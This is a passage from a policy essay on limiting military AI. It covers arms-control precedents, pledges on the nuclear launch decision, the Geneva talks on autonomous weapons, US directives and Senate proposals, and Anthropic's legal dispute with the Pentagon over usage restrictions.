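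The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles because a country able to block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In 1983, American satellites detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Verification had worked, but it could not keep the United States in the treaty once American leaders decided they wanted missile defences more. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

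Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but in these three, military value explains the outcome better than verifiability does. The laser ban survived without inspections, while the missile treaty had good verification but ended when one side's incentives changed. The biological weapons case shows how much a determined violator can hide. AI for finding targets has high military value and is hard to verify, so a general ban on it has worse prospects than any of these three agreements had.

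Letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons looks more like the blinding laser, since most leaders don't want to do it anyway. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for agreement than other areas of AI or nuclear policy. Traditional arms control is in poor shape. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor.

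### Limits worth keeping alone

Some limits do not need an agreement, because they protect the army that adopts them. In the games, a state whose rival deploys gets 2 for deploying and 1 for refraining, so deploying gains it one unit. If its own system would add more than one unit of expected harm to its own side, the state should refrain whatever the rival does.

The comparison is usually between a restricted system and an unrestricted one. Suppose an unrestricted drone force has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster for its owner, such as attacking a neutral country, and the disaster would do the owner 100 units of harm. A rule that cuts the chance to 0.5 percent prevents 1.5 units of harm on average. If the army loses one unit of military advantage by following the rule, it should adopt the rule even if no enemy ever does. If it loses two, it should adopt the rule only if the enemy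 agrees to a similar one.

Nuclear forces already follow this logic. Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. As Patell and Guest point out, these locks can stop an individual but not the military as a whole, so they do little to reassure an enemy. The United States fitted them anyway, because a stolen or misused warhead would be a disaster for the United States.

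Similar limits on military AI would include geographical boundaries that keep drones away from friendly troops and neutral states, and a cap on how many targets a drone group may attack before someone renews the order. The cap would also limit the damage if an enemy took over the software. Checking a proposed target against a second, independent source saves lives, and it is worth doing on military grounds alone whenever it stops an army from wasting a missile on a school. In its new doctrine, the Pentagon likewise expects AI to compare data from several platforms to corroborate what each one reports.

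An enemy who learns of a limit may try to exploit it, for instance by sending more targets than it allows. Commanders can reduce that risk by keeping the exact number secret and changing it as the fighting requires. They are free to do both because nobody else has to verify the limit.

In the war in Ukraine, an army that gave up autonomous guidance altogether while its enemy kept it would lose more drones to jamming that same day. Ukraine could reasonably accept such a limit only if Russia accepted it too and Ukraine could quickly find out if Russia stopped complying.

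## Treaties, national rules and company limits

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, and the European Union's AI Act exempts military uses. Governments and companies have instead produced separate pledges, policies and contract terms, most of which concern autonomous weapons or the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Very few cover decision-support software such as Maven, which staff used to prepare the strike on the school in Minab.

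The table shows the main limits as they stood in late November 2026.

| Instrument | What it limits | Danger it addresses | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledges | Letting a machine decide to launch | Automated nuclear war | The governments that made them, politically but not legally |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | Unlawful attacks, mass killing | Nobody before 2028 at the earliest |
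| Legal reviews of new weapons | Weapons that would break existing law | Unlawful attacks | Parties to a 1977 treaty, and the United States by its own policy |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons without testing and senior approval | Malfunctions, unintended attacks | The Pentagon, which can rewrite it |
| Senate committee's draft | The same, plus AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Malfunctions, automated nuclear war | Nobody unless Congress passes it |
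| Company terms | Some uses of a company's model | Unreliable autonomous weapons | Customers who accept the terms |

### Pledges about the launch decision

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such a decision. By some counts, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control in some form. None of these promises is a treaty, and nobody checks whether governments keep them.

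The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise much broader than the Lima statement. Suppose software merges satellite and radar data into a convincing false alarm, a language model drafts the list of options, and a president picks one and launches. His government would have kept to the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. It might have broken the 2022 promise, depending on how much the duty officers had to do themselves. The Lima statement rules out only a machine that launches on its own, which few leaders want.

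Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account. He also worries that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure during a conventional war and provoke retaliation, a danger that a pledge about launching cannot address. He says India attacked such infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan.

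The US rule on keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions is less certain than it was. Guidance accompanying President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security forbade agencies to remove humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump rescinded both documents in June 2026 and ordered officials to write new policies within 90 days. The ban has lapsed unless the new policies repeat it. Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but this is a statement of policy with no penalty.

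In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against this one.

Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to first commit formally to keeping effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement. He also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. These reports would do more to address false warnings than another promise about the launch decision. They would also be much harder to get, because a government would have to describe some of its most secret systems to its enemies.

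### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments adopted this treaty in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and they have added protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a new set of binding rules for autonomous weapons. It would divide the weapons into two tiers:

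- Prohibited: weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people directly.
- Regulated: all others, with limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and with a human able to step in.

The regulated weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and the Red Cross would confine them to places without civilians. Under these rules, Russia could not lawfully have sent its drone to search the area around the Zaporizhzhia petrol station. The limits on area and numbers would also slow a runaway clash between two automated forces. A drone that hunts military trucks on an empty road could still be used, even though it would kill the drivers, because the proposed ban covers weapons that target people, not vehicles.

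The ban on targeting people is the part most relevant to the mass killing that Stuart Russell fears. It might stop armies from buying the weapons, so that a future dictator would not inherit a stockpile of a million, though it would not stop a government that had already decided on a massacre.

In September 2026, the expert group that runs the Geneva talks agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the experts left its legal nature open. Their text follows a similar two-tier plan. According to the German foreign ministry in Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, the first tier would prohibit fully autonomous weapons completely beyond human control, and the second would regulate weapons with some autonomous functions.

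A ban that covers only weapons completely beyond human control could prohibit almost nothing. Somebody launches every drone and chooses roughly where it goes, so a government can nearly always claim that its weapons are under some human control. China has supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, but in a 2018 paper it defined them so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started.

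According to the Head Topics article, the September text also lacks key provisions on whether weapons are traceable, predictable and reliable, and leaves out AI that selects targets for humans to approve, of the kind Israel used in Gaza. Campaigners have also complained that governments have paid too little attention to the spread of autonomous weapons and to their use against a state's own population, where they could make the most difference to mass killing.

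### The November conference

The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years, and the latest met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline.

The members settled for less in the early hours of November 21. The expert group has two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The American delegation had asked for five. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the mandate uses a weaker verb. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reports.

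The treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that advocacy groups blamed that week's obstruction largely on Russia. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the conference never reviewed how well states were implementing the existing protocols.

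Russia has long maintained in the talks that existing humanitarian law is enough. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, while 166 states voted for it. The United States also opposes a binding treaty but has put more effort into alternatives. American diplomats have argued in papers for the expert group that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. In 2021 they proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Two years later, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though Russia and China haven't.

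The best argument for the American and Russian position is that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. An army that sends a drone to kill farmers breaks the law, whatever software the drone uses. A treaty would take years to draft, would probably rely on definitions that the technology had made obsolete, and would restrain only the states that obeyed it. Arkin also hopes that machines might one day behave better than soldiers, which is another reason not to ban them too soon.

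Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing law is too vague to help much. It requires feasible precautions but does not specify whether an army may launch a weapon when nobody knows what it will hit. The Red Cross holds that users who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will find it hard to comply with the law. Timing also matters, because armies that have built their plans around a weapon will be much more reluctant to give it up.

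More states have backed negotiations than have pushed for a binding treaty. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026) reports that nearly 100 states pushed for a binding treaty at the November conference. Germany is willing to negotiate a binding protocol but would also consider something weaker if all states could accept it.

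Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write a separate treaty, as other governments did for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia could not block it but would not have to join. Trade in antipersonnel mines nearly stopped after the 1997 treaty, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But in 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because they feared a Russian invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, since the states nearest to Russia are the most interested in drones that jamming cannot stop.

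### Control or judgment

Many supporters of a treaty want its central rule to be "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. No treaty contains the phrase. Most definitions of it require that people understand how the weapon works and where they are sending it, have time to think, can intervene, and can be held responsible for the result.

Meaningful control is different from having a human in the loop. An officer who approves a hundred Maven proposals in an hour is in the loop for every strike, but 36 seconds each is hardly enough time for meaningful control of any. The crew of a warship's close-in gun may have more control, even though the gun fires by itself, because they know it shoots at fast objects flying towards the ship and they can switch it off. A crew that sends a drone to search a district for trucks knows much less about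 what will happen.

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately looser. A commander can exercise this judgment before launch, when deciding where and why to use a weapon, and the appropriate level can change with the weapon and the battle. This flexibility makes sense for a gun that defends a ship from missiles, but it also makes the rule very hard to break, since the Pentagon decides for itself what was appropriate. Meaningful human control sounds strict, but governments that agree on the phrase may still disagree about how many seconds an officer needs to exercise it.

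### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 treaty is the oldest rule in the table and one of the least known. It requires each party that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the treaty but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. States don't have to publish the results of their reviews, and many appear not to carry them out.

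A legal review works best for a weapon that stays the same, such as a bullet, because lawyers can study the wound it makes and reach a verdict that holds for decades. A drone's recognition software may change every few weeks, and a version that worked over fields may fail in a town. It is also debatable whether a programme like Maven counts as a "weapon, means or method of warfare" and is therefore covered by the rule.

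A Pentagon memorandum of autumn 2026 on counter-drone systems shows how speed can affect reviews. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who denies a request must send written reasons to a special task force, and if an official does nothing for 30 days, the matter goes to the defence secretary's office. Some details may have changed, because Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy soon afterwards.

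The memorandum nearly reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement, because the official who says no has to justify it. This is defensible for a system that shoots down drones over an American base, since its targets are usually machines and a slow approval could leave soldiers without protection. The same procedure would not suit weapons that hunt people or vehicles. If an army changed the software in those weapons every week, it would replace each version before a 10-day review of it was over.

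### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and designs that reduce the chance of an unintended attack. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from a panel of senior officials, both before formal development and before fielding. The directive therefore deals mainly with malfunction and reckless deployment.

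The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has large exemptions. Weapons that attack only targets a human has selected do not need review by the senior panel, and neither do supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. Maven is not a weapon under the directive, so the senior panel does not review it. CSIS proposes treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon could also extend the testing and review rules to such software without calling it a weapon.

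Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and then to review it every year. By late November, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text from the public, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The argument was well suited to Hegseth because it concerns the risk to the side using the weapon and applies whatever Russia or China does.

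An update could also improve the directive. The technology has changed a good deal since 2023, and Just Security argues that the definitions need updating but not overhauling. But a defence secretary can replace any new version by signing another.

### The Senate's attempt to write it into law

Congress could make the rules harder to change. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a set of them into its draft of the annual defence bill, based largely on a proposal by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted them into the text, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the covered systems would have to:

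- allow human operators to supervise them, intervene and shut them down;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets;
- pass tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If people outside the Pentagon are allowed to see it, it could begin to provide the error rates they lack.

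The rule on supervision is stricter than it looks. The Russian drones that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia had no communication antennas, so nobody could have supervised them or called them back. An American copy would presumably break the rule. But the link was cut because of jamming, so the rule would ban much of what makes autonomy useful in Ukraine, unless a drone that aborts its own attack counts as having a fail-safe, as the Pentagon would surely argue.

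The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. AI could still contribute to a nuclear launch by producing false warnings or drafting the options that people choose from.

The committee would give more testing work to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

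None of these provisions is law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress returned from the November midterms still needing to negotiate and pass the defence bill, and that disputes over total spending and Iran were holding it up. Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill to be settled together with the Pentagon's funding, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the provisions are dropped this winter, they will have a good chance of returning, because Democrats won both chambers and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the committee in January.

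### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can restrict military use of its AI model by contract or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic did both, and its dispute with the Pentagon has become the main test of whether such limits can last.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition that gives the company's side of its negotiations with the Pentagon. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed. In March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

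Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* adds that he accepts the military's authority over operations and regards the two exceptions as broad areas of use that do not interfere with operational decisions. His position on weapons is a conditional form of precautionary restraint, since his objection would weaken as the models improved.

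The Pentagon argues that the government should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the laws, and an officer who breaks them can face trial, whereas a software company answers to its owners. On this view, a company that can train a model to refuse lawful tasks can block operations the government has approved, possibly in the middle of a battle. NSPM-11 addresses this concern by directing agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

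This argument is strong against a supplier who changes a product after delivery, but weaker against one who states the limits before the sale, because the Pentagon can then buy from somebody else. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). If so, that is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's hidden restrictions, and equally of letting any such model choose whom to kill.

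### Two courts, two laws

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California struck down one of the two designations. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found no evidence that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models in national security systems. She wrote that the company's technology was no riskier than "any other ‘black box’ artificial intelligence model".

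Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude. MeriTalk reports that the department remained free to drop Anthropic by lawful means, and that by June it had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers. The case was about retaliation and the limits of a procurement law. It did not settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful or safe, or whether a supplier has a right to impose its terms on a military that rejects them.

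The other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. The law in the California case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority decided training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits this description. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also said they did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

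In practice the Pentagon has won so far, since one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of its supply chain. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On October 13, the company asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that applies to every contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

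If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have to think carefully before training a model to refuse military tasks. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

### Why one company's refusal does little alone

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government moved against Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit sounds close to Anthropic's condition, but it depends on rules that the Pentagon writes. One of them, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop, and a new version could require even less.

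The Pentagon is also installing Google's Gemini on its classified networks, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Suppose five companies make good enough models and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the Pentagon would find a willing supplier about two times out of three. An army can also run a freely available model that no company controls.

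Even if every company adopted the same limit, it would cover only part of the danger. Anthropic's two exceptions did not forbid Claude's reported work on target lists for Iran, because people approved the strikes. A drone that recognises trucks with a small onboard computer does not need a large language model. A company's refusal can still delay a dangerous use and draw attention to it. Few people outside the field had argued about fully autonomous weapons before a supplier gave up a $200 million contract over them.

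### Firebreaks

Kimball proposes that nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. He does not describe the design, but the simplest kind would be a list of equipment, such as warning radars and nuclear communications satellites, that targeting software may not recommend as targets without a senior officer's approval.

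A firebreak of this kind would address inadvertent escalation, which the Geneva talks and the nuclear pledges barely cover. A country could adopt it alone, for its own protection. The list would be hard to draw up, because an American planner may not know that a particular Chinese radar also warns of nuclear attack, and China may not want to reveal it. Doing so would show the United States which Chinese targets matter most. China could also exaggerate, listing half its radars to gain protection for those with no nuclear role. Talks could at least start with objects whose nuclear role everyone already knows.

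### An incidents agreement for machines

The two navies with automated boats in the disputed strait needed shared rules for how to behave around each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of collisions and near misses between their warships and aircraft. Ships had to keep clear of each other, signal dangerous manoeuvres in advance and stop simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side. American and Soviet naval officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or what they carried, so neither side had to inspect anything.

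In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. In the strait, a rule requiring uncrewed boats to identify themselves with a standard signal might have kept the first navy's boats from coming close to investigate. A rule against aiming a targeting radar at a vessel that has not fired would have prohibited the second navy's response. Each navy would also give the other a direct line to a duty officer who could recall its boats.

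Navies could write such rules into their software and test them without showing each other the code. Each side could also monitor the other's compliance, because its own boats would record every radar that illuminated them. This makes an incidents agreement much easier to check than a promise of human control.

The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is a start, but it lets officials talk only after something has gone wrong. If a clash lasts forty seconds, those talks would come too late to save the boats, though they may help stop the two governments from fighting over them. Rules of behaviour would work earlier, but they would be easy to abuse, because a navy planning a surprise attack could send in its boats with the peaceful signal switched on. The 1972 agreement was meant for rivals who wanted to avoid a war, and a new one would not help Russia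 and Ukraine, who are already fighting.
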